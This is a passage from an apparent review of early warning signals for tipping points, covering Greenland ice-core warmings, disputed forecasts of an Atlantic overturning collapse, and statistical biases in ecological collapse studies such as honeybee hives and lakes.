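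A different threshold applies to warmings with signals in both variance and autocorrelation. If the two are independent, the chance of both at one warming is 0.05², or 0.25 percent, and the chance of at least one such case among 17 is 4.2 percent, so a single double signal would be significant. Peter Ditlevsen, another referee, objected that variance and autocorrelation are linked in red noise. The researchers replied that increases in the two estimates are independent as long as the system itself does not change. Even if they are independent, one double signal is weak evidence, because a chance of just over 0.30 percent per warming, instead of 0.25, would raise the total above 5 percent.

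### Disagreement between the cores

The five increases in variance in the five-year NGRIP record are harder to dismiss. The binomial probability of five or more increases is about 0.1 percent. Six records and four indicators make 24 counts, and multiplying by 24 to correct for this still gives a probability of about 3 percent. But the researchers also tried many ranges of periods for the wavelet indicators, so this correction may be too small.

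The other cores give only partial support. Variance increased before three warmings in NEEM, two in the 20-year version of NGRIP, and none in GRIP. Autocorrelation increased significantly before four warmings in GISP2, two in the five-year NGRIP record, and none in NEEM or GRIP. GRIP and GISP2 are only about 28 km apart, so a signal from the regional climate should appear in both.

Hummel and colleagues compared wavelet coefficients between cores at periods of 20 to 60 years, which all the records can resolve. No record had more than three significant increases in the wavelet coefficient or more than two in the Hurst exponent. No warming had a significant signal in the same indicator in all six records. The signals were most consistent for warmings 1, 6 and 12, counting back from the most recent. Before warmings 6 and 12, variance and the wavelet coefficient increased in NEEM and in the two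 finer-resolution NGRIP records.

Some technical choices also changed which warmings had signals. Both wavelet indicators increased before warming 1 with one standard wavelet shape and before warming 12 with another. In the original NGRIP measurements, which are unevenly spaced in time, both variance and autocorrelation increased before warmings 6 and 12, but no warming had signals in both wavelet indicators.

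Ditlevsen considered signals that appear in only some cores or indicators to be obvious false positives. The researchers replied that a real signal could be hidden in one core and visible in another. A different laboratory measured GISP2, and the researchers filled the gaps in its record with random values. Sea ice affects the oxygen ratio more in the northwest, where NGRIP and NEEM are, and less snow falls there. With one value every 20 years, a 200-year window contains only ten values. All this could explain missing signals, but local conditions could equally have created the signals that do appear. The referee Marlene Klockmann asked whether a robust signal shouldn't appear regardless of which laboratory measured the core. The final paper attributes such differences to uncertainty in the data, which is reasonable but limits what the indicators can establish.

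Ditlevsen also noted that a typical 2,000-year cold period contains only about ten independent 200-year windows. The researchers replied that sliding windows give 360 values at five-year spacing, and that the surrogates have the same length as the data. The second point is the important one, because the surrogate windows overlap just as the real ones do. The test may still have too little power to detect a modest slowing.

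After Klockmann's review, Hummel and colleagues added a more direct estimate of the recovery rate, which is less sensitive to changes in the random shocks. It showed significant slowing before only one warming, number 12, where variance and autocorrelation had also increased. They call the evidence inconclusive because, in the most detailed record, variability increased before more warmings than chance would explain, but the measures of recovery time mostly did not. They find no clear support for a tipping point in a fast part of the climate system but do not rule one out.

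### Stronger shocks or slower recovery?

A rise in variance alone could mean that the shocks became stronger. The analysis by Sørbye and colleagues suggests that this confusion affected two other recent studies, which had reported rising autocorrelation before five of the 17 warmings. Those studies assumed that σ was constant, so the formula for v turns any rise in variance into a rise in a. If a starts at 0.5 and the variance doubles, the formula gives a new a of 0.79, even if the shocks grew stronger and recovery did not change.

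Sørbye and colleagues let variance and memory change separately. They also replaced red noise with a model in which correlations fade much more slowly, as they do in many climate records. They required a 95 percent probability that memory had increased, but none of the 17 cold periods in NGRIP exceeded about 90 percent. When they let variance change separately in one of the earlier models, its signals disappeared except for one, which they consider spurious, in a record of just 70 points.

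In simulations, their method gave false positives in fewer than 1 percent of series without an increase. But it detected only 29 percent of real increases in series of 200 points and 67 percent in series of 1,000, partly because many of the simulated increases were small. Thirteen of the 17 cold periods have fewer than 500 points. The lack of signals is therefore much stronger evidence against a large, regular slowing than against a small one.

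### Recovery after volcanic eruptions

Variance and autocorrelation measure slow recovery only indirectly. It would be better to time the climate's return to normal after repeated disturbances, which volcanic eruptions in effect provide. Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, used hundreds of large eruptions that left sulphate in the NGRIP core. Single eruptions differ too much to compare, but averaging over many gives a fairly constant disturbance and removes most unrelated climate variation.

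Lohmann divided each cold period into thirds and averaged the response to the eruptions in each third, using eight measurements from the core, including oxygen, dust, sea salt and the thickness of annual layers. The first thirds contained 160 eruptions, the middle thirds 181 and the last thirds 185. The average sulphate peak stayed about the same, so the eruptions were of similar size throughout. The response was the same in all three thirds, whereas it should have been larger and slower in the last if the climate had been approaching a tipping point.

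Yet the variance of all eight measurements increased over the same cold periods. Part of this increase may come from the annual ice layers, which grew thicker over time in 19 of 22 cold periods. Thicker layers lose less of their year-to-year variation to mixing and diffusion. Lohmann estimates this could raise the variance by up to 8 percent. The measured increases were larger, although for some measurements the difference is within the statistical uncertainty.

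The main advantage of the eruption test over the other indicators is that it does not depend on the strength of the background noise. However, it averages over all the cold periods, so it could miss slowing that occurred before only a few warmings. Lohmann also does not report how much slowing the test could have detected. Some eruptions may themselves have triggered warmings, before the cold state had weakened enough for recovery to slow.

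The results differed for the abrupt coolings that ended the warm periods. In the last third of those periods, the response of oxygen, dust and sea salt was stronger and lasted about two years longer. The other five measurements showed no such change, and the averages are too noisy to time the recovery precisely. Variance also increased before the coolings in every measurement except dust, although the thinning of the annual layers should have reduced it. Hummel and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found early warning signals before coolings in three Greenland cores, and they note that a future weakening of the Atlantic overturning would resemble these coolings more than the warmings.

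## Warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface and cold water south at depth, which helps keep northwestern Europe mild. Scientists have measured its strength continuously only since 2004, so studies of its stability over a century or more depend on indirect records (proxies), mainly sea temperature and salinity.

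Climate models give limited guidance on how close a collapse might be. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that the circulation does not collapse abruptly this century in any of the models behind the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but many researchers suspect that such models make it too stable. Some have therefore looked for critical slowing down in proxies for the circulation.

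### Eight proxies and a restoring rate

*Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2021) examined eight proxies, four based on sea surface temperature since 1870 and four on salinity since 1900. The main temperature proxy is the average temperature of the subpolar gyre, a system of rotating currents south of Greenland, minus the global average. This region has cooled while most of the ocean has warmed, perhaps because a weaker circulation brings it less heat.

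Besides variance and autocorrelation, Boers used an indicator called the restoring rate, λ. If x is a proxy's distance from equilibrium and η is random forcing, then

dx/dt ≈ λx + η

The system returns to equilibrium when λ is negative, and λ reaches zero at the tipping point. Boers estimated λ in sliding windows by regressing the changes in x on x, using a method that allows for changes in the strength and memory of the forcing.

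Over the past century, λ rose almost linearly from near −1 to near 0. Boers tested 24 trends (three indicators for each of eight proxies) against phase-randomised surrogates, and 23 were significant at the 5 percent level. The trends are not independent, because several proxies cover the same region and the three indicators for each proxy come from the same series.

Boers ran the same test on historical simulations from 15 climate models. λ rose significantly in six models when he used the simulated strength of the circulation and in three when he used the main temperature proxy, but no model showed a significant rise in both. Six and three are each more than chance would usually produce, but Boers took the patchy results as a reason to doubt the models. The test may instead give too many false positives, as his 2018 test on ice cores did. The lack of overlap is also a problem for the proxy,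 which should lose stability when the circulation does.

### From a fitted model to a date

Peter Ditlevsen, who had found no warning signals before the abrupt warmings in Greenland, came to a different conclusion about the modern Atlantic. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, fitted a model of a tipping system to the subpolar temperature proxy:

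dX = [r − A(X − m)²] dt + σ dB

Here X is the proxy, r is the distance to the tipping point, A and m are constants, and σ dB is random noise. While r is positive, the system has a stable state at m + √(r/A) and an unstable one at m − √(r/A). As r shrinks, the two states approach each other, and at r = 0 they merge and disappear, a change called a saddle-node bifurcation.

Near the stable state, disturbances fade at the rate α = 2√(Ar), and the variance is σ²/(2α). Squaring the rate gives

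α² = 4Ar

If r falls in a straight line, so does α². An analyst can therefore estimate α² over time, extend the line to zero and read off the year.

In one version of the calculation, r begins to fall in 1924 and reaches zero 133 years later, in 2057. By 2020, 37 of those years remained, so r was at 28 percent of its original value. Variance is proportional to 1/√r, so in the fitted model it had grown by a factor of 1.9. The forecast depends heavily on whether variance really grew that much over the century, and therefore on the quality of the early measurements.

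For their main estimate, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen chose the parameters that made the whole record most probable. They then simulated 1,000 series from the fitted model and estimated a collapse date from each. Their corrected best estimate is 2065, with a 95 percent range of 2037 to 2109. The original range was 2025 to 2095, before *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) fixed two coding errors, one of which had made the best estimate eight years too early.

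All 1,000 series come from a system on its way to collapse, so they do not serve as a null model. Their range expresses uncertainty only about when the collapse will happen. To address whether it will happen at all, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen compared variance and autocorrelation in 50-year windows with their levels before 1924. Both exceeded the range of normal fluctuation from about 1970 onward. This comparison assumes that the early and late measurements are equally good.

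The date also requires r to have fallen steadily since 1924 and to continue falling at the same pace. The choice of proxy matters too. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the global average temperature, because global warming should heat the subpolar region more than the average ocean. They also tried other multiples, with these corrected results:

| Multiple of global average subtracted | Best estimate | 95% range |
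|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| 2 | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| 3 | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

They chose the multiple of two by comparing the proxy with more direct estimates of the circulation between 1957 and 2004. They acknowledge that the real uncertainty is larger if their model is wrong, and that the circulation might collapse only partially.

### How better coverage can look like a warning

Chen and Tung (2023) argue in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* that Boers's signals come from changes in how people measured the ocean. The EN4 salinity dataset divides the ocean into one-degree by one-degree boxes. Before 1950, only a few percent of the boxes in the relevant regions had any measurements in a typical month. Coverage later improved, but below the surface in the subpolar Atlantic it never exceeded 50 percent.

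Where nobody took measurements, EN4 uses the usual value for the season, so the grid box shows no departure from normal. An average over many such boxes hardly varies. As real measurements replace the default values, the variance of the average rises even if the ocean has not changed.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a region has 200 boxes. All share a salinity anomaly with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from month to month. Each box also has its own independent monthly deviation with a variance of 10, and unmeasured boxes count as zero. If n boxes have measurements, the regional average has

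variance = (n/200)² × (1 + 10/n)

correlation = 0.9 / (1 + 10/n)

| Boxes measured | Coverage | Variance | Month-to-month correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.275 | 0.82 |

Variance rises 55-fold and the correlation nearly doubles, although the shared anomaly keeps the same strength and memory. The correlation rises because local deviations cancel better in a larger sample, and this also moves the estimated λ toward zero. Boers's regression corrects for changes in the forcing on the ocean, but not for these changes, which are in the measurements.

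Chen and Tung tested their explanation on two climate models, CCSM4 and GFDL-ESM2M, whose salinity proxies had no warning signal. The models provide a value for every box in every month, so they kept only the values for boxes and months in which somebody had measured the real ocean, then recalculated λ with Boers's code. An upward trend appeared in both models.

According to Chen and Tung, Boers replied with synthetic data that imitated EN4's gap-filling, in which an unmeasured box keeps 90 percent of the previous month's anomaly. This filling adds artificial memory where gaps are common, mostly in the early decades, so by itself it should counteract a rise in autocorrelation. Chen and Tung object that Boers placed the artificial gaps without regard to where the real ones were. When they applied the same filling only to boxes that actually lacked measurements, the false signal remained.

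The experiment shows that changes in coverage can produce the signal, but two models are too few to show how often they do. The experiment also does not cover every proxy. Boers had found a significant rise in λ in the temperature proxy of GFDL-ESM2M, so this model lacks the signal only in salinity.

Chen and Tung also report that two of Boers's salinity proxies have the wrong sign. A stronger circulation brings more salt to the subpolar Atlantic, so the recent rise in salinity there would indicate strengthening. The error does not affect variance or λ, which stay the same when the sign of a series is reversed, but it undermines the claim that all the proxies indicate a decline.

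### Surrogates that imitate the measuring process

Phase-randomised surrogates cannot show whether a rise in variance comes from the ocean or from changes in measurement coverage. They are generated from the finished series, which already combines the ocean's behaviour with the effects of sparse early measurements. Because the surrogates have no systematic rise in variance, the test can correctly reject the null model in either case.

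A suitable surrogate has to begin one stage earlier:

1. Simulate a complete ocean whose stability does not change.
2. Delete the values for every place and month without a real measurement.
3. Add measurement errors typical of the instruments in use at the time.
4. Fill the gaps with the method used for the real dataset.
5. Calculate the proxy, remove its trend and estimate the indicators exactly as for the real data.

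Each surrogate then contains any false trend that the observing process creates. If the trend in the real data exceeds nearly all the surrogate trends, changing coverage is an unlikely explanation. Chen and Tung carried out the most important part of this procedure, the deletion, but a p-value would require many simulated oceans. The simulated ocean must also vary realistically from place to place, because that variation determines how misleading a small sample can be.

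### Dates from the 2000s to never

The most detailed criticism of the predicted dates is *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024), which Boers co-authored. It first tested the methods on 10,000 series from a linear model that cannot tip, with a falling average and random forcing whose memory increased. The method of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave a collapse date for every series. Extending the trend in autocorrelation gave a date for about three quarters of them. Extending the trend in λ gave a date for about half, as expected if the estimated slope were equally likely to be positive or negative.

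Ben-Yami and colleagues then simulated a simple two-variable model of the Atlantic that has a tipping point but does not exactly follow the assumed equation. The tipping dates estimated from the simulated data were usually too early. The fitted equation still passed the standard check of fit about as well as it had for the real proxy, so passing that check is little evidence that an estimated date is right.

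Disturbances in the fitted equation also fade very quickly, with a characteristic time of about four months before 1924, whereas the circulation in climate models varies most over periods of 5 to 100 years. The method can therefore misclassify a slow natural swing as movement toward a tipping point.

The dataset makes an even larger difference. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used HadISST, a temperature dataset whose gap-filling method damps variability where measurements are sparse. Among the datasets that Ben-Yami and colleagues compared, only HadISST had a variance that increased over the whole period, and they attribute at least part of the increase to this damping. For the same proxy, the estimated dates ranged from the 2000s with HadISST to the 3000s with another dataset, ERSSTv5. With other proxies, some dates were later than 4700. A third dataset has 200 versions that represent its uncertainty,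 and for some proxies almost a quarter of them gave no collapse. Ben-Yami and colleagues published before the 2025 correction, but an error of eight years is small compared with this range.

They do not reject the warning signal. In an earlier study, Ben-Yami, Boers and others carried the datasets' uncertainties through the calculation of the indicators and found that λ still rose significantly. With the same uncertainties, the estimated collapse dates ranged from 2050 to infinity. The data can therefore contain evidence that the circulation has become less stable even if they contain almost no information about when it would collapse. Variance is the least trustworthy of the three indicators because gap-filling affects it most.

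### A simulated collapse without the usual signals

A warning method should also work on a system known to collapse. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated such a collapse with a full climate model in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*. They kept greenhouse gases at preindustrial levels and added fresh water to the North Atlantic at a very slowly increasing rate. Fresh water makes the surface water less dense, so less of it sinks. The circulation weakened gradually and then collapsed around model year 1758, losing about four fifths of its remaining strength in a century.

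The researchers applied Boers's procedure to three 300-year periods before the collapse and found no consistent increase in variance or autocorrelation. Both indicators declined over the whole approach to the tipping point. The results were similar when the researchers used the strength of the circulation itself instead of the proxy, so the proxy was not the only problem.

Van Westen and colleagues also applied the method of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen to 150-year windows, about the length of the real temperature record. Most windows gave inaccurate collapse dates. A window starting in model year 1427 gave a good estimate, but one starting in 1503 did not, even though it was closer to the collapse. Natural swings lasting decades caused the difference. The estimate was accurate only when variance and autocorrelation both rose, and they concede that the 2023 forecast could be right because both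 rise in the real record. But the example does not show how often a date is wrong even when both rise.

*New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023), a preprint of the study, reports that variance rose but autocorrelation fell in the final 150-year window examined, which ended about 50 years before the collapse, so a forecaster who required both to rise would have given no warning.

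*Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reported more encouraging results from an earlier simulation in another climate model. Variance and autocorrelation rose up to 250 years before the collapse, though the significance varied with latitude. Detecting this required about 550 years of monitoring, more than three times the length of the real temperature record. Together, the two simulations suggest that the usual indicators can work but may fail in a record as short as the one we have.

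Van Westen and colleagues propose a different signal, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. When the circulation carries fresh water out of the basin, any weakening leaves more behind, which weakens the circulation further. In the simulation, this transport reached its minimum about 25 years before the tipping point, and its variance rose consistently beforehand. In *Optimal Observation Locations for Early Warning of the Onset*, Smolders, van Westen and Dijkstra (2025) similarly found that salinity near the southern boundary gave the best warning of a collapse in the same climate model. A physical mechanism makes the new signal more plausible than a purely statistical pattern. However, van Westen and colleagues identified and demonstrated the signal in the same simulated collapse, so it still needs testing on other models, including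 runs without a collapse.

### The eastern subpolar Atlantic

*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, including Ben-Yami and Boers, 2025) examines a smaller region where surface water sinks and feeds the deep part of the circulation. It uses autocorrelation instead of variance. Autocorrelation rose in recent decades in all four temperature datasets examined, and the paper reports that memory in the random forcing did not cause the rise.

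Shin and colleagues used 50 simulations from one climate model as a benchmark. The simulations start from different conditions but share the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences, so subtracting their average removes the common trend and leaves natural variability. The real ocean provides only one run, so they also tried detrending single simulations with moving averages of different lengths. They chose a 44-year average because it best reproduced the natural variability found using all 50 runs. Testing the method this way reduces the risk of artefacts from detrending.

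Autocorrelation began to rise clearly in the 1990s in the observations, but only in the 2040s in the simulations. Shin and colleagues attribute the delay to the model being too stable. A measure of freshwater transport supports this, since its simulated value around 2050 about matches the observed value around 2000. If they are right, the real circulation is losing stability earlier than the model predicts. However, they agree with the earlier critics that nobody should extrapolate this trend to a collapse date.

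Coverage remains a concern because the observed signal emerges in the 1990s, when measurements were improving. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that these improvements partly explain why the datasets agree better once that decade is included. The simulations show how a stable or weakening ocean would behave, but they have complete coverage throughout, so they don't show how gaps in the measurements would affect the signal. Applying the historical gaps to all 50 runs and ranking the observed rise among the results would test the combined effect of ocean behavior and incomplete measurement.

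### Disputes in 2026 about what a collapse would look like

Some of the newest work challenges the assumptions behind the indicators. The title of *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) contradicts the long decline that Boers linked to a loss of stability. A circulation can lose stability before it weakens much, but without a decline, the case for a loss of stability would depend more on the disputed indicators.

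The speed of warming may matter as well as the amount. In the climate simulations in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026), the circulation remained stable up to 5.5 °C of global warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, but collapsed at about 2 °C when carbon dioxide rose faster. These experiments compare rates of change in one model and do not test a warning signal against a null model. Still, they are a problem for any forecast that assumes a slow approach to a fixed threshold, as the fitted model of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen does.

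*Predicting tipping points* (2026) notes that random disturbances or rapid change can push a system out of its current state without the saddle-node bifurcation that the usual forecasts assume. It is also unclear whether the collapses in climate models are permanent moves to another stable state or temporary responses to the forcing.

Another proposed precursor is a shift in the Gulf Stream. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated the ocean in much finer detail, again with slowly increasing fresh water. The current near Cape Hatteras, on the US east coast, drifted north and then jumped 219 km in two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellite data show a northward trend there from 1993 to 2024 (p < 0.05), and underwater temperatures show one from 1965 to 2024 (p < 0.01). These p-values apply only to the northward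 trend. How useful the shift is as a warning depends on how often the Gulf Stream drifts or jumps in simulations where the circulation does not collapse.

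## Warning signals before population collapse, and the bias from studying only collapses

Ecologists look for critical slowing down before fish stocks, coral reefs and lake communities collapse. They often test indicators of this slowing on historical records, which they usually choose because a collapse occurred. As a doctoral student, Carl Boettiger began to suspect that this choice alone could create warning signals. In *prosecutors fallacy* (2012), an entry in his online notebook, he recalls suggesting to his supervisor, Alan Hastings, that some of the ancient climate shifts in the study by Dakos and colleagues might have been chance events. The two published the argument as *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012).

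The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that a defendant who matches the culprit's description is unlikely to be innocent, because an innocent person would be unlikely to match it. This doesn't follow, since several innocent people in a large city may match. The ecological version mistakes the probability that a collapsing population shows a warning signal for the probability that a population showing the signal will collapse.

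Suppose that 5 percent of populations collapse within some period, and that the signal appears in 80 percent of those that collapse and 20 percent of those that survive. Among 1,000 populations, the expected numbers are:

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Survive | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Most alarms are false, as in the earlier example of market crashes. The chance of collapse after a signal is 40 in 230, or about 17 percent.

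The 50 collapses alone can't show whether the signal is reliable, because they don't show how common it is among survivors. A researcher who studies only the collapses may still consider it reliable after finding it in 40 of them. If 80 percent of survivors also had the signal, a population with it would still have a 5 percent chance of collapse, but if only 2 percent of survivors had it, the chance would be 68 percent.

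### Chance collapses in a constant environment

Survivors are not the only problem, because a collapse can also occur without any tipping point approaching. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population in which individuals are born and die at random, at rates that depend on the population size n:

births = eKn²/(n² + h²)

deaths = en + a

Here e is the death rate per individual, K sets the upper limit on births, h is the population size at which births reach half that limit, and a is additional losses, such as from harvesting. *Prosecutor Fallacy As Large Deviations* (Boettiger, 2013) gives e = 0.5, K = 1,000, h = 200 and a = 180 for a later run of the model. With 300 individuals, the rates are about 346 births and 330 deaths per unit of time, so the population tends to grow. With 200, they are 250 births and 280 deaths, so it tends to shrink toward extinction. The threshold between recovery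 and extinction is about 250 individuals, and the population is stable at about 500.

All parameters stayed constant, so recovery never slowed. Even so, random births and deaths carried 266 of 20,000 simulated populations across the threshold. (The preprint also gives the total as 1,000 in one place, but the later run consisted of 20 batches of 1,000, which suggests that 20,000 is correct.)

Boettiger and Hastings took the 500 time points before each of the 266 collapses, stopping while the population was still above the threshold. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in sliding windows of 250 points and measured the trends with Kendall's tau. Both indicators rose much more often before these collapses than in a random sample of all the runs. A second model, in which a population can settle at either of two sizes above zero, had a similar bias. Anyone who had only the records of the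 collapses would have found evidence of critical slowing down, even though it was not occurring in these systems.

After a moderate fall, a population's births exceed its deaths, so it usually recovers. To collapse by chance, it needs a quick run of losses that takes it to the threshold before it recovers. Neighbouring values in such a run are similar, which raises the autocorrelation, and they lie far from the average, which raises the variance. As the sliding window moves toward the collapse, the run fills more of it, so both indicators rise. The effect is weaker if measurements are too infrequent to catch the fall, or if the fall takes up only a small part of the window.

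Ending each record before the final fall begins may not be enough, because it requires knowing the population's equilibrium, which is expected to move if conditions are deteriorating. Cutting the record earlier could also remove a real signal, and a forecaster watching a population in real time would not know where to cut.

Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of a system approaching a saddle-node bifurcation, the kind of tipping point that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed for the Atlantic. One parameter measures how fast the system approaches the bifurcation, and is zero if conditions are stable. The estimate did not differ from zero in any of the 266 runs. The fitted model is less likely to give a false alarm because a real approach has to change the equilibrium, the speed of recovery and the noise together, in fixed proportions. Boettiger and Hastings caution that the method is still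 not immune to the fallacy.

### Can the bias itself predict a collapse?

In response to these results, the ecologist John Drake suggested that if rising variance and autocorrelation are more common before chance collapses, they might help to forecast events that researchers had considered unpredictable. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, reply that the same pattern comes before any large excursion, whether or not a collapse follows.

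They showed this with a continuous-time version of red noise, which has only one stable state and so cannot tip. They selected the runs that fell at least 4 units (about 3.6 standard deviations) below the average. Both indicators tended to rise before these drops too.

Any warning from the pattern would be short, because large excursions, though rare, happen quickly. For an excursion of size L and noise of strength σ, the typical waiting time grows in proportion to e^(L²/σ²), while the final move out to L takes a time that grows only as ln(L/σ). Doubling L from 2σ to 4σ multiplies the waiting time by about 160,000 but only doubles the duration of the final move.

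Drake's argument is right in a limited sense, because a population that has fallen far below its usual size is closer to the threshold. But a simple count of the population would also show this. In a constant environment, the population will probably still recover, so most alarms would be false.

### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

Any alarm needs a threshold. A low one catches more collapses but also gives more false alarms. In an earlier study of this trade-off, Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, proposed estimating both error rates for each dataset:

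1. Fit one model with constant stability and another that steadily approaches a bifurcation.
2. Simulate 500 series from each fitted model.
3. Calculate the indicator for every series.
4. For each possible threshold, count how many series from the approaching model exceed it (detections) and how many from the stable model do (false alarms).

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots detections against false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen series from a collapsing system scores higher than one from a stable system. The AUC is 0.5 for an indicator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

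Boettiger and Hastings found that common indicators could have severe error rates even when the data came from the assumed models, and that performance varied between datasets. Their alternative indicator is the difference in how well the two models fit,

δ = 2(log L₁ − log L₀)

where L₁ is the likelihood of the data under the approaching model and L₀ is the likelihood under the stable one. It separated the two cases better than variance or autocorrelation. This advantage depends on one of the models being a reasonable approximation. If a sudden external shock or a rapid change in conditions causes the collapse, neither model describes it.

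Real systems can also violate the assumptions in ways that more data will not fix. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows that fairly simple ecological models can collapse without a rise in the usual indicators, depending on how disturbances spread among their variables. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but have no critical transition. Researchers therefore have to estimate error rates from real populations that survived as well as simulated ones.

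### Honeybee colonies that survived

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) covers honeybee colonies that survived as well as colonies that collapsed. It analyses ten hives from a 2018 experiment in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* and eventually collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five against the mite, and these survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Bees keep a healthy hive near 35 °C in summer, so temperature is a possible measure of colony health.

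The researchers first simulated a colony in which foraging bees die at a slowly increasing rate. In this model the colony shrinks smoothly to nothing instead of dropping suddenly from a large size, but theory still predicts critical slowing down. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in simulated records of 10,000 days (27 years), but only after about 1,600 days. One-year records had no lasting significant signal at any sampling rate.

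In the real hives, both indicators often rose before a collapse. To see whether they could distinguish the two groups, the researchers recalculated them as new data arrived, without using later measurements, and scored the trends by AUC:

| Trend | Daily average temperatures | 20-minute temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

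Variance and autocorrelation were close to useless as warning signals, or worse, because they often rose in the healthy hives too. A fall in mean temperature did slightly better, which makes sense if a colony shrinks gradually before it dies, since the mean then follows the decline directly.

However, ten hives are too few to rank the indicators. With five hives in each group and each hive counted as one case, an AUC has to reach 0.84 to pass even a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. None of the values in the table comes near that. A moderately useful indicator could easily have scored 0.5 by chance, so the study is good evidence against a highly reliable signal but not against a weak one.

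Even the best indicator would have been little help to a beekeeper. Proverbio and colleagues chose the threshold for falling temperature that best separated these same hives, and required the trend to stay above it for at least five days. With daily data, the alarm sounded in all five healthy hives but in only three of the five that collapsed. With the 20-minute data, it sounded in all ten, at a median date of 20 September for the infested hives and 23 September for the healthy ones.

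Autumn cooling is one likely reason. Most hives in both groups had an abrupt change in their temperature pattern in October. Temperature was also a poor guide to colony size, which sometimes fell while the hive stayed warm. Proverbio and colleagues suggest measuring colony strength directly and more often. This currently requires a trained observer to inspect the combs at night.

### Lakes with and without a transition

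O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used far more series. They divided long-term plankton records from nine lakes around the world into 44 series with a critical transition and 242 without one. A change counted as a critical transition only if it was abrupt both over time and in relation to environmental conditions, and if the lake showed signs of two alternative states. Several well-known abrupt changes did not qualify.

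The researchers gave the indicators favourable conditions by trying several ways of removing trends and seasonal cycles and keeping the combination that gave the best predictions for the lakes with transitions. The most successful group of methods combined several plankton series and added new data step by step. Its estimated probability of a correct classification was 59 percent with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data, but both 95 percent intervals included 50 percent. The traditional method, which used sliding windows on one series at a time, was right only 29 percent of the time with yearly data.

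The value of including survivors is clearest for EWSNet, a machine-learning model that estimates the probability of a transition. The table gives results for two versions of the model, one trained on rescaled data and one on data that were not rescaled.

| EWSNet version | Data | Transitions detected | False alarms without a transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| Not rescaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
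| Rescaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| Rescaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |

The first version of EWSNet would have looked excellent if tested only on past transitions. But if 5 percent of lakes were heading for a transition, an alarm on monthly data would raise a lake's probability of one only to about 5.7 percent. On yearly data, alarms were slightly more common in lakes without a transition. O'Brien and colleagues did not adapt EWSNet to individual lakes, as its developers recommend, so a tailored version might do better.

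The 44 lake series come from only four lakes, so they are not 44 independent transitions. Some kinds of plankton may not slow down even when the wider community does, and treating them as representative would make the indicators look worse. The classification of transitions is also a best guess from observations. Still, a lake manager would face the same difficulties, and no indicator was reliable on both kinds of lake.

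### Experiments that did find signals

Boettiger and Hastings argue that replication is the only way to avoid the fallacy. In an experiment, researchers choose which populations to put under stress and can report on all of them, whatever the outcome. Boettiger and Hastings cite three laboratory experiments and one on a whole lake. In one of these, Drake and his colleague Blaine Griffen found warning signals before extinction in populations whose environment was deteriorating, which they compared with control populations.

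A more recent experiment suggests that warning signals depend on what causes the decline. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* (Cerini, 2025) reports on automatically monitored populations of *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled organism, under increasing stress. As the researchers gradually added a pollutant, the organisms first swam more slowly and then became smaller. Statistical warning signals appeared next, before numbers fell. This sequence did not occur when the researchers introduced predators instead. Theory predicts such a difference, because critical slowing down requires gradual change.

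Even gradual stress does not guarantee a usable warning signal. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, researchers raised the temperature of experimental populations every 15 days and expected a tipping point on day 60. They sampled every three days, so a 15-day window contained only about five measurements, which is very few for estimating variance or autocorrelation. The signals' failure to predict the epidemic may therefore reflect the sampling as much as the theory.

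*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, recommends running experiments or comparing replicate systems where possible, and treating a signal as a hypothesis to investigate.

### Requiring the rise to accelerate

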